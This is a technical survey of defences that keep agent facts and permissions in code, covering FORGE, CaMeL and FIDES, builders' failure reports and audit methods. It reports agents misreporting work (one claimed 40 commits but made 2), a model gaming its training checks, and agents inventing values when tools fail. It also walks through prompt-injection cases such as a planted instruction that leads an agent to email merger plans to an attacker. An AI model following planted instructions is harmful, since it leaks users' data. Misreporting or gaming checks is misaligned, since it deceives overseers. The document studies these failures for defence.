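x is tainted  if  x is untrusted input, or x depends on something tainted
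x is secret   if  x is sensitive input, or x depends on something secret
block x       if  x goes to an outsider, and x is tainted, and x is secret
```

The definitions of "tainted" and "secret" are recursive, so a label carries through any number of steps. Datalog allows recursion, and evaluation still always finishes with an answer.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document and email her the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address.

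| Event | What happens | Tainted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A system message sets up the agent | No | No |
| 1 | The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2 | The agent asks for the vendor's document | No | No |
| 3 | The file system returns the document | Yes, at source | No |
| 4 | The agent asks for a sensitive internal file | Yes, through event 3 | No |
| 5 | The file system returns that file | Yes, through event 4 | Yes, at source |
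| 6 | The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes | Yes |

The monitor blocks event 6 without having to recognise the planted instruction or work out why the agent opened the internal file. The rule doesn't cover email to colleagues, so the user can still get her summary.

The rule also blocks harmless messages. After event 5, the agent can't email the vendor even a thank-you note. Code can't determine which parts of the conversation the model used to write the note, so FORGE assumes that the model used all of them.

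Palumbo and colleagues tried a similar attack five times on an agent using GPT-4.1-mini. When only a prompt told the agent not to send secrets out, it sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker every time. With the rule on, the attack never succeeded, and the agent completed a harmless task in all five trials. The agent still tried to email outsiders six times, so the rule worked without making the model harder to deceive. Five trials of one attack demonstrate the mechanism but are too few to establish a success rate.

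### The two conditions behind the guarantee

FORGE guarantees that no forbidden action runs, on two conditions.

*Every consequential action must pass through the monitor.* FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries. If a tool opens a network connection some other way, that connection bypasses the monitor. In the AgentDojo tests, FORGE also didn't check the agent's final reply to the user.

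*The facts given to the monitor must be true.* In the merger-plan test, code used a file's location to decide whether it was untrusted. If an employee had saved the vendor's document among the company's own files, event 3 would have had no label. The monitor would then have applied its rules correctly and allowed the merger plans to be sent.

A builder who can't label data by its source might instead use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe a system that changes a document's label from untrusted to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has examined it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. In the vendor example, an attacker whose text got past the classifier would also get past the Datalog rule, because event 3 would count as trusted.

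Hiding the hostile text from the labelling model reduces this risk. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) does this for websites. A model is given the page's structure with the content removed, and labels the parts that outsiders can write. It can still get a label wrong, but a hostile review can't cause the error because the model doesn't see the review's text.

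Some rules need a model to read the content. Palumbo and colleagues set up a personal assistant that may tell Alex's manager when Alex is free but not why he is busy. Code can't tell whether a sentence gives a reason, so the Datalog rule calls a model to check. In their example, the model rejected a draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and accepted a second one that gave only times. They acknowledge that a single missed reason would breach Alex's privacy, and that nobody knows how often a determined attacker could cause such a miss. But code controls which agents may query which others, so a mistake by this model can't open a new route to Alex's data.

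### Keeping the planner away from the text

FORGE lets the model read hostile text and then limits what it can do. CaMeL, a system from the paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), instead separates the model that plans from the model that reads. The planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program. For the vendor's document, the program might be:

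```
doc     = read_file("vendor_document")
summary = reader("Summarise this document", doc)
send_email(to=user, body=summary)
```

Here `reader` is the separate model, which CaMeL's designers call quarantined. It reads the document but has no tools, and the planner never sees its output. A planted instruction can spoil the summary, but it can't add a line to the program that opens an internal file, because the program is written before the reader opens the document. The interpreter that runs the program also tracks where each value came from, so it can enforce rules such as not sending private data to people who may not see it.

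A CaMeL program can branch on what the reader finds, but the planner has to write every branch in advance. That rules out requests like "do whatever is on my to-do list today", where nobody knows the steps until someone has read the list.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, handles more of these requests by keeping the usual loop, in which the planner chooses each step after the last. When a tool returns untrusted text, code puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then do one of three things:

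- It can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it.
- It can ask a quarantined model a question about the text. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can inspect the text. Code then marks the whole conversation as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from that point on.

For some tasks, the planner needs only a little information. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed in her latest emails, the planner can have the quarantined model check for a proposal and then read its yes-or-no answer. A builder can let the agent continue after it reads that answer, because one bit can't hold an instruction.

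These protections can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each using CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent never read that instruction, but its request to the agent that sends messages included the summary from the agent that read the database. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

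Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the remedy. They set no rules about where data may go, so these results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

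### What the defences cost on AgentDojo

The table gives results for GPT-4o. The "ordinary agent" reads everything its tools return.

| Test | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, 2026 | None | 25.2% | 79.0% |
| | FIDES's rules, ordinary agent | 1.0% | 32.2% |
| | FORGE's own rules, ordinary agent | 0.8% | 57.3% |
| Costa and colleagues, 2025 | None | 152 attacks | 84.3% |
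| | FIDES's rules, ordinary agent | 0 attacks | 41.9% |
| | FIDES | 0 attacks | 50.0% |

The completion rates from 2025 are averages over the benchmark's four parts, and the attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues found the benchmark had scored incorrectly. In their test, the rules alone stopped every attack. Hiding text in variables made the agent more useful because the conversation stayed trusted for longer. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed about 61% of tasks.

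FORGE's own rules allow more work because they check each argument of an action. Suppose an agent reads an untrusted invoice and then tries to pay the landlord. FIDES's rules block any payment after that. FORGE's rules allow it if the user asked for a payment and named the account. But the comparison probably understates FIDES, because Palumbo and colleagues applied its rules to AgentDojo's own agent, apparently without the hidden variables.

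FIDES had an advantage of its own, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it would have to mark every field that an outsider could write to, which would probably block more legitimate work.

CaMeL also stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but later papers report low task completion rates. *Kairos* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1 among other models, reports that 0.2% to 0.4% of attacks succeeded and that CaMeL completed 38% to 40% of tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

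CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. On a different benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that putting CaMeL in every agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

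*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects that such comparisons are unfair because they count a blocked task as a failure, although many companies already have a person approve every consequential action, and a system that tracks provenance needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs. The user has to approve ten actions if the agent just reads the email, but only has to make one decision if she vouches for it first. Vouching saves effort but is riskier, because the agent will trust any planted line she overlooks.

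### A false price

An attacker can mislead an agent with false data, without planting an instruction. Suppose a company asks its agent to compare three suppliers' documents and order 100 units of a spare part from the cheapest. Supplier A charges $14 per unit, B charges $12 and C charges $19, but C's document lists $9.

Under CaMeL, the program reads the documents, extracts the prices and picks the lowest, as planned. Under FIDES, the quarantined model returns 9.00, which is a valid number. FORGE's rule about outgoing messages doesn't apply because no secret is involved. The agent recommends C. The value matches the document, so rereading the source won't reveal the problem, as it would with an accidental extraction error.

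The policy determines whether the agent also places the order. A strict policy would stop an order if untrusted data had influenced any part of it, including the choice of supplier. The looser FIDES policy for purchases and payments on AgentDojo checked only whether the planner's conversation was trusted, so the planner could pass on the quarantined model's choice of supplier without inspecting it, and the order would go through.

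Restricting the reader to short answers doesn't solve this either. One of Costa and colleagues' examples is a request to book a hotel if its rating is above 4. The planner learns only "true" or "false", which is too short to carry an instruction, but whoever controls the rating can still decide whether the hotel is booked.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness in agents that use a web browser. It tested the masking system that Nikolić and colleagues built, in which the planner can get only numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and list choices from untrusted text. The test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates whatever a model outputs after reading hostile text. With five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded overall. Only six of the 56 attack scenarios used false data instead of an instruction, and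 in those, 43% to 63% of attacks succeeded.

SPIDES stopped all the attacks. Once the planner has seen an untrusted value, the system asks the user to approve any further consequential action. But Zverev and colleagues assumed that the user would always recognise an unsafe request. A buyer who sees an order for 100 parts at $9 each may not know that the real price is $19.

### Protecting actions and protecting content

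All these defences control what an agent does more tightly than what it tells people. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call. When Palumbo and colleagues combined FORGE's rules with a prompt that repeated the user's request, only 10 of 4,745 attacks succeeded, and all 10 were of this kind. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES doesn't protect against attacks that only change text. A planted sentence could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it without breaking a rule.

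A policy could bar all untrusted text from replies, but then the agent couldn't summarise a vendor's document. Costa and colleagues suggest showing the label to the user instead. In the spare part example, code could print "price taken from supplier C's document, not confirmed" beside the recommendation. The buyer would then know who could have written the price, but not whether it is true.

Checking the number requires a source that the document's author can't change, such as a signed contract. If there is none, a gate can compare the recommended price with the amount on C's order form just before the agent buys. If the form lists $19, the gate stops the order. If C does charge $9, the price was correct.

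## Failures that builders report from their own systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose what goes wrong and count how often it happens. Companies and individual developers have also described failures in agents they were building. Their accounts cover problems that benchmarks rarely include, such as keeping rules up to date, but few give numbers.

### A refund agent that took the customer's word

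Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes an internal test at Salesforce in early 2025. An engineer posing as a customer typed "my very valid and very verified email" to a refund agent. The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to pay the refund.

Salesforce then stopped letting the model decide whether a customer is verified. The refund process became a graph of steps, and the refund step can start only after a verification function returns success, so the customer's wording no longer matters. The model still decides how to ask politely for the order number. Mui gives no failure rate from before or after the change. One test shows that the model could make this mistake, but not how often a real customer could have exploited it.

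The remedy also depends on what the function verifies. O'Reilly's *The price of adoption euphoria* recounts how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through Meta's AI-assisted account recovery. The system sent password-reset links to addresses that the attackers supplied, because the code behind the agent never checked that those addresses belonged to the accounts. A verification function that emails a code to whatever address the customer gives, then waits for her to type it back, would return success for those attackers too, because it proves only that they control the address. The function has to send the code to the address already on file.

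Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns* reports a smaller case second-hand and gives no figures. At Vivint, a home-security company, the agent didn't always send customers a satisfaction survey. Salesforce replaced the model's choice with a deterministic trigger, which is an easy fix when code can tell when to send the survey.

### A coordinating model that stopped handing out work

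Bernstein is a tool that runs several coding agents at once. Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration* reports that the tool's predecessor used a language model, called PAPA, to manage 12 agents during a competition. PAPA read the agents' status, set priorities and assigned tasks. It stopped several times, even though its prompt contained 350 lines of instructions against stopping, and the agents that depended on it ran out of work until a person intervened.

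Over about 47 hours, only about 3 of the 12 agents did real work. One claimed 40 commits (saved changes to the code) but had made 2. Another made none and posted 283 messages. The main account counts 138 of them as complaints about having no tasks, which the agent's prompt forbade. Bernstein's *ADR-001*, a record of the design decision, describes the messages as almost entirely complaints.

The developer replaced PAPA with ordinary code that fetches the open tasks, groups them by type into batches of one to three, and starts an agent for each batch. Each agent exits when it has finished its batch. When an agent reports a task as complete, code checks for evidence, such as whether a file exists or the tests pass, and puts the task back in the queue if the evidence is missing.

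The completion check should catch claims like those about the 38 missing commits, no matter who assigned the work. Fixing PAPA's stoppages required the new scheduler. But the developer changed the scheduler, the agents' lifespan and the completion check together, and gives no figures for a comparable run afterwards, so nobody can tell how much each change helped. The documentation describes its numbers as anecdotal, with no published raw data.

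One system's builders report that their scheduler can't work out whether "add tests" means tests of single functions or of the whole system, and that it can't change the plan when an agent discovers that the plan was wrong. A model may still split the user's goal into tasks at the start. If it splits the goal badly, the scheduler will hand out the wrong tasks without detecting the mistake.

### Two hundred wrong booklets

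In the Google developer forum post *Systematic failure of LLM agents on deterministic layout tasks*, a user describes trying to get agents to lay out a 12-page booklet of A6 pages, to be printed on A4 paper and stapled through the fold. About 200 attempts with different prompts and agent setups produced no correct layout. The agents kept making the same wrong assumptions about page order. Adding agents, having them review each other's work and taking a majority vote didn't help.

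Code can produce the page order from one rule, because two pages that sit side by side on a folded sheet always add up to 13:

```
sheet 1:   front  12 | 1     back  2 | 11
sheet 2:   front  10 | 3     back  4 | 9
sheet 3:   front   8 | 5     back  6 | 7
```

Agreement among attempts does not protect against a mistake that most of them share, as with repeated translations of a rule. A program that checked the pairs would at least have rejected the bad layouts.

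If 200 independent attempts had all failed, the true success rate would very likely be below 1.5%. These attempts weren't independent, though, and the task may have been unclear. An A4 sheet holds eight A6 pages, four on each side, so 12 pages fill one and a half sheets. The layout depends on what goes on the spare half and on which edge the printer flips the paper over. The user insists that there is exactly one correct page order but specifies neither, and doesn't name the model. The user suggests a rule engine and a validator, with the model limited to planning and explaining, but offers this as a hypothesis for discussion and reports no test of it.

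### A checked hint and an unchecked answer

Three Dots Labs, a small company that teaches the programming language Go, reported a failure in a part of its product that its check didn't cover. *Shipping an AI Agent that Lies to Production*, from August 2025, describes a "mentor" that gives hints to students whose programs don't work. On large exercises, the model often diagnosed faults that didn't exist. The company therefore had an agent try to repair a private copy of the student's program before the mentor gave any hint. If a repair works, the diagnosis is probably right, and if every attempt fails, the mentor can tell the student that it couldn't find the fault.

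Students can also ask questions in a chat. One asked whether assigning a slice (Go's usual kind of list) to another variable makes a full copy, and the model wrongly agreed that it does. The company wrote to the student with a correction, switched the chat to a better model and gave it Go's documentation to search. The company gives no error rate for either the hints or the chat.

A better model and more documentation make such an answer less likely. Running four lines of Go would have settled this particular question:

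```
a := []int{1, 2}
b := a
b[0] = 9
fmt.Println(a[0])    // prints 9, so b is not a separate copy
```

The design can also fail at its first step, where a model decides whether a message asks for help with an exercise or is just a question. Only a request for help triggers the repair, so if the model mistakes such a request for a question, the check never runs.

### Facts that expire before the action

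A fact can be true when code reads it and false by the time the agent acts on it. O'Reilly describes a decision that is based on a snapshot but carried out later, after the stock has changed or a person has intervened. A stronger model can't fix this, because the change happens after the model has received its facts.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent about a spare part:

```
T0   14:00   code reads the stock: 3 units
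     14:02   another customer buys 2, leaving 1
T1   14:03   the agent proposes to sell 2
```

If the gate compares the order with the 3 units mentioned in the conversation, it approves the sale and the shop promises a part it doesn't have. The gate should read the stock again at 14:03, when it will find 1 unit and reject the order. Even then, another sale could slip in between the second reading and the update. The database can close that gap by doing both at once:

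```
UPDATE stock SET quantity = quantity - 2
WHERE  part = 'A17' AND quantity >= 2
```

If this changes no rows, there weren't enough units, and code can tell the agent so. The shop could instead reserve the parts when the customer first asks. That keeps the fact true while she decides, but it turns other buyers away if she never orders.

Rechecking a fact is harder when it is the reason for an action rather than a condition for it. Suppose an agent sees that 3 units are left and decides to order 50 more, but a delivery of 60 arrives before the order goes out. The order is no longer needed, but no rule forbids it, because the supplier is approved and the order is within budget. To catch this, code has to record the values it gave the model and reread the relevant ones before placing the order. The builder also has to decide how big a change matters, or the code will stop the order because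 somebody bought a single unit.

An agent's own notes can go out of date in the same way, over much longer periods. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates outages in cloud services, keeps files of what it has learned. In *The Agent that investigates itself*, sanchitmehta (2026) acknowledges that old entries can mislead the agent once a service changes. As of March 2026, the team relied on timestamps and notes that mark entries as outdated, and had no systematic solution.

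### When the rules become the problem

The same team had earlier run into trouble by constraining the model too tightly. *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent* (sanchitmehta, 2025) reports that the engineers didn't trust the model, so they built a separate tool for every action and put guardrails on each. Within two weeks they had more than 100 tools. They added a tool for each unusual request, a guardrail for each misused tool, and an exception whenever a guardrail blocked legitimate work. The backlog grew faster than they could clear it, and the agent could handle only situations they had foreseen.

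The team also tried dividing the work among more than 50 specialised agents. Problems that needed more than four handoffs between agents almost always failed, and some agents passed a task back and forth without making progress. The team ended up with five core tools and a few general agents. Two of its most useful tools let the model run standard commands for managing cloud systems.

The follow-up gives one of the few before-and-after figures in these accounts. For new kinds of incident, the share of investigations that on-call engineers judged to have addressed the actual cause rose from 45% to 75% after the team gave the agent a workspace of files, including the source code of the services it was investigating. The post doesn't give the number of incidents or rule out that a newer model contributed.

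This is compatible with what Salesforce learned, because the two companies changed different things. Salesforce required a check before a payment. Microsoft's team loosened the limits on how the model searches for facts, which still came from logs and code. People still review the agent's code changes before accepting them. A company also knows the steps of a refund in advance, but it can't know which query will explain a future outage.

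Microsoft's team shifted part of one task from the model to code. It had been putting performance measurements straight into the prompt and asking the model to spot anomalies, which caused more tool failures than anything else. Now the model writes a short program and the system runs it on the data. Tool failures on this task fell to zero, according to sanchitmehta. The analyses could still be wrong, as model-written queries can be.

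Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports a similar experience with d0, its internal agent for questions about company data. It abandoned what it calls "brittle, individual function calls for every metric" and let the model query the data through a read-only schema. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools*, a summary of Vercel's experience, reports that under the old design every unusual case needed a patch and every new model required readjusting the constraints. After the change, the agent succeeded on 5 of 5 test queries, up from 4. A difference of one query is too small to justify choosing a design, but the complaint about upkeep matches Microsoft's.

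A model's instructions also need maintenance. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* (2025) describes how the prompt for Sidekick, an assistant for shop owners, filled up with special cases and conflicting guidance as Shopify added tools. Shopify now includes each instruction only alongside the tool result it applies to.

Shopify also had to update its checks, both the code validators and the model judges, because a model in training learned to pass them without doing the task. When asked for customers whose accounts were enabled, the model searched for the word "enabled" among the tags that shops attach to customers instead of checking the account-status field. The query was well formed but selected the wrong people. Shopify reports that syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99% after the update, but checking syntax alone can't detect that a query uses the wrong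 field.

### Gates that are in place but don't work

Details of the platform can break the division between code and model even when a builder has designed it correctly. Salesforce warns of several such faults in its guidance for Agentforce builders. The guidance doesn't give counts, but builders can reproduce the faults because they are properties of the product.

Agentforce can hide an action from the model until a variable is true. In the guidance's example, a bank transfer stays hidden until `validation_passed` is true. Code has to set that variable. If the model sets it, the model's unchecked output is enough to unlock the transfer, which is the same problem as with the "verified" email.

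The platform also doesn't hide an action once the model has used it. If `validation_passed` stays true after a transfer and the model has no instruction to stop, it may request the same transfer again. Code should set `validation_passed` to false as soon as the transfer has gone through.

A third fault is harder to notice because it affects only some conversations. Builders can put checks in a block that runs after the model responds. But if an action is set to let the agent display its result directly, the platform leaves the loop as soon as the model selects that result for display, and the block never runs. Salesforce recommends moving essential logic to the start of the next subagent. That works for updating a variable, but it is too late for checking what the customer has already seen.

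Code at the start of a subagent runs again after every tool call. A builder who puts payment code there, expecting it to run once, could charge the customer several times for one message.

### Advice without a case behind it

Much of the published material recommends this design without reporting what happened when somebody used it. Most of O'Reilly's article, which calls its design a reference architecture, does the same, apart from the Instagram attack. Its advice on stale facts is sound because anyone can follow the reasoning, but its claims about cost need more support.

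According to the article, strict checks will send some cases to people needlessly. It calculates the average cost of a decision as the cost of computing plus the escalation rate times the cost of a person's time. If a model call costs 5 cents and a review costs $5, a decision costs 15 cents on average when 2% of cases go to a person, and $1.05 when 20% do. The formula is useful for comparing models, but it leaves out the cost of wrong decisions that pass every check. The article also doesn't supply an actual escalation rate to use in the formula, such as the one Pacella and colleagues measured for new employees' accounts.

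OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) demonstrates the division on an invented money-laundering case. Code checks the model's claims against calculations, and a person decides whether to start drafting a report. By default it makes no model calls, so a default run shows only that the code works. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism*, on AI-drafted reports of suspicious activity, describes itself as an architectural blueprint and promises "zero-hallucination compliance". Builders have reason to ask for results from a running system before believing that promise.

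### How far to trust the reports

Builders' reports of failures are generally easier to believe than their reports of fixes. A single refund test can show that something went wrong, but showing that a fix works requires counting failures before and after it while keeping everything else the same. Microsoft's shift-log team counted how often sections were silently empty, but most of the builders here didn't publish comparable figures.

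Even reports of failure are selective. Salesforce's refund story introduces the product that solves the problem. The Information reported that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models, but the company disputed that it had lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, an executive told Morgan that models drop instructions as workflows grow and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. That may well be right, but it is also an argument for buying the hybrid product, and it came without a comparison of the old and new versions.

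These accounts can't show how often the division fails, because a team that added gates, saw no improvement and removed them has little reason to write about it. None of them covers whether staff checked answers less carefully because code was involved. A company would have trouble noticing this in ordinary use, since the errors that staff overlook don't appear in its statistics.

A direct comparison of agents is useful, but errors in the test can distort the result. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, January 2026) compared agents that answered questions about software projects. An agent that queried a database scored 100%, while one that searched the same data as files from a command line scored 52.7%. Goyal, who works for Braintrust, a company that sells tools for this kind of testing, also reported problems with the test. People who examined the command-line agent's misses found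 that some of the expected answers were wrong or ambiguous, and they corrected five questions. After these corrections and some repairs to the command-line tool, the gap narrowed considerably.

The database agent had scored 100% against the uncorrected answers, so it must have matched the faulty ones too. In later runs it occasionally made mistakes. An agent with access to both the database and the files consistently scored 100%. It often checked its queries by searching the files, and it used about twice as many tokens as the database agent.

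## Testing whether a system keeps the division

Even if a design assigns every fact to code, a model may still settle some of them in the running system. An audit can look for these cases in five steps: tracing each stated fact to whatever established it, rerunning the code that establishes facts, giving the agent failed and altered tool results, swapping the model, and comparing the final text with the record.

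### Tracing each fact

Suppose the airline agent tells the customer whose meeting moved, "You booked this economy ticket 74 hours ago, and your insurance doesn't cover a moved meeting, so I can't refund it." The auditor traces each fact in this reply back through the log to the step that established it.

| Fact in the reply | What the log contains | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket is economy | The booking tool returned "economy" | Code |
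| She booked 74 hours ago | The tool returned a date and time, and no code did the subtraction | The model |
| Her reason is a moved meeting | The model picked this category from her message | The model |
| Insurance doesn't cover that reason | A rule returned "not covered" for the category | Code, using the model's category |

A trace that ends at a model call reveals a leak. The leak in the second row is a real finding, because nobody meant the model to do arithmetic and a short function can do it instead. The airline can hardly avoid the leak in the third row.

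Tracing requires a complete log. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) deleted tool calls from the logs of 48 runs by two small models. Repeated runs still agreed perfectly because the same calls were missing from all of them. A check for required tool names detected the deletions in only half of the runs, since the other runs didn't require any tools. Comparing each log with a separate list exposed every deletion. The program running the tools had written this list as each call finished. The log and the list came from the same process, though, so the comparison would miss a fault that affected both.

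A model is a poor substitute for a person in this step. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in tool results and tested whether automated methods could find the step at which an agent first relied on an error. The best method, which used a model, found the exact step in 45 of 88 runs.

### Rerunning the fact layer

The auditor next reruns every logged tool call with its original arguments, using a copy of the data from the time of the call. The results should match the log. If they don't, something other than the arguments and the stored data affected them, such as a clock, a live data source or a model call hidden inside a tool. For example, a count of hours since booking will differ unless the log includes the time that the code used.

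A hidden model call in a tool breaks the division between code and models, but it can still return the same answer every time. Matching results from repeated runs therefore don't prove that the tool makes no model calls, and somebody still has to read its code.

### Repeated answers and supported answers

Rerunning the whole agent, including the model, measures how much of its behaviour repeats. Khatchadourian (2026) did this with invented financial cases in *Replayable Financial Agents*. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, ran three times on each case in a task about faulty data. It reached the same decision every time in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order every time in only 26%. In one case, about a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that escalates a case to a person.

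Newer models show the same gap. In *DFAH-Bench*, about 95% of the decisions by GPT-5.6 Terra and 94% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 matched the most common decision for the case. For the full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results, the figures were 52% and 45%. A different sequence may be harmless if two independent lookups only swapped order. But in one of three runs on the same case, Sonnet 5 worded a search of past fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two runs found a record of 50 similar cases. All three runs escalated the case, so no one could tell from the final decisions that one run had less evidence.

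The number of runs also affects the score. If an agent gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer the rest of the time, three independent runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the auditor runs both systems the same number of times.

Agreement can also come from the surrounding code. In the older experiment, when the code couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it recorded the last option on the list. For the faulty-data task, that option was "quarantine". The code didn't log when it did this, so nobody can tell whether the model chose "quarantine" for the negative price.

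An agent can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *DFAH-Bench*, a small Granite model answered "investigate" in all three runs for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although the rule required escalation at 1,000 cents or more. Khatchadourian also tested two model judges on invented banking cases with known answers. One gave its most common verdict 98.7% of the time but was right on only 54.5% of requests. The other was less consistent, at 93.1%, but was right on 82.6%.

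An audit therefore needs a separate measure of whether the evidence supports the output. Khatchadourian defines it for a single run as:

```
evidence support = supported claims / checkable claims
```

Suppose the airline agent tells the customer in each of ten runs that her ticket is economy, that she booked 74 hours ago, that she has insurance, and that the insurance covers a moved meeting. The answer is the same every time, but its evidence support is 3/4 because the policy contradicts the last claim.

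*Replayable Financial Agents* proposes this measure but doesn't apply it, and the experiment's logs were missing some of the tool outputs the measure requires. To use the measure, a builder has to store what each tool returns during the run, because a later lookup may return something else. Somebody also has to judge each claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, separates five things that existing systems often confuse: whether a claim has a citation, whether the source is relevant, whether it supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left out other evidence. Of these, code can easily test only whether a claim has a citation.

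### Failed and altered tool results

A builder can test how an agent handles bad results by adding a layer of code between the agent and its tools to change what the tools return. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes such a layer, which also records each run. If the builder makes a tool fail and the agent's reply still contains a value for the missing fact, the model has made that value up. Many models do this when a tool fails without reporting an error.

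The tests should also include tool results that look normal but are wrong. On average, the five agents tested with *AgentCheck* passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but fewer than half of those in which the data was faulty. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes how to create such faults: the call succeeds and the result keeps its format, but a number changes by 20% to 60%, a list loses an item or a field changes. The experiment also included faults aimed at one tool, and more than a quarter of these never took effect. An auditor should exclude such runs, or the agent will seem to have handled a fault that never occurred.

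The right response depends on what else the agent can read. If the auditor changes the booking time to 20 hours ago and nothing contradicts the new time, the agent should allow the cancellation. If it still refuses, saying the customer booked too long ago, that is a leak, because the agent isn't using the record.

The system should notice if other data contradicts the altered result. In one *SSCBench* test, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation but left it unchanged. The agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. The agent had already received the unchanged reservation from another lookup in only 17 of those 101 runs. It received that data afterwards in 27 runs and never received it in the other 57.

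In most of these failures, the agent hadn't looked for evidence, so it had none to ignore. Code can reread the reservation after every attempted change and report an error if the reservation is still the same. In the other 17, the agent had the facts and still failed, so code should also write the confirmation.

Another test changed a trip's return date to one before its departure. Both dates appeared in the same tool result, yet the agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. Comparing the two dates in code would have caught the error.

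### Swapping the model

Switching to a different model may change the agent's wording and proposals, but it should not change the facts that code supplies or a gate's verdict on the same proposal and record. If a fact that code is supposed to supply changes with the model, the model is determining it.

Swapping models can also reveal a safeguard that depends only on how one model tends to behave. In the test with the unchanged reservation, GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation in all 29 runs and relied on the false report in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it and relied on the false report in all 30. A company that had tested only Luna might conclude that its system verifies changes, then lose this protection when it switches models. Even the same model may stop rereading. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, four models went from relying on the false report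 in 76 of 115 runs to relying on it in all 115.

The harshest test of a gate is to replace the model with a few lines of code that always propose a forbidden action. If any of these actions goes through, the system was relying on the model not to propose them. The test takes little time or compute, so a builder can run it after every change to the policy.

### Comparing the final text with the record

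Searching the record for each number in a finished text isn't enough to check it, because a number can appear in the record but refer to something else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents and found 53 that the agents' results didn't support. Of these, 47 were in the agents' files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A search for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

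Their own checker, which uses no model, also compares the words around the number with the labels around each match in the files. It then tries decoys, which are nearby numbers the paper doesn't report, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583. If a decoy matches as well as the real number, the match is weak evidence of the number's source. The checker accepted 85 numbers, and people judged 78 of them correctly sourced.

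Most of the numbers the checker didn't accept were also correctly sourced, so a failed check is a reason to look at a number but doesn't prove it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. On numbers that neither method had been tuned on, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were right.

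Financial reports have the same problem. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked in *NumTrace* how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. *NumTrace* therefore checks separately whether a number matches its source and whether it refers to the right company, quantity, period, unit and scope. Across GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 68% to 82% of the faulty claims passed the first check and failed the second.

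For the airline, this means checking that "74 hours" belongs to the booking the customer asked about. Code can do this by comparing booking numbers, much as it compares entry identifiers in a shift log.

The audit's own code also needs testing. When Zhu and colleagues fixed bugs in their scoring program, the share of Claude's claims that passed the second check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed.

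### Auditing an agent that runs a simulator

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) combined several of these steps in an audit that other builders can copy. Their agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a deterministic simulator of water chemistry. The model writes an input file, and PHREEQC calculates the result and writes a report. The agent can also request a second file that lists selected values with more digits than the report.

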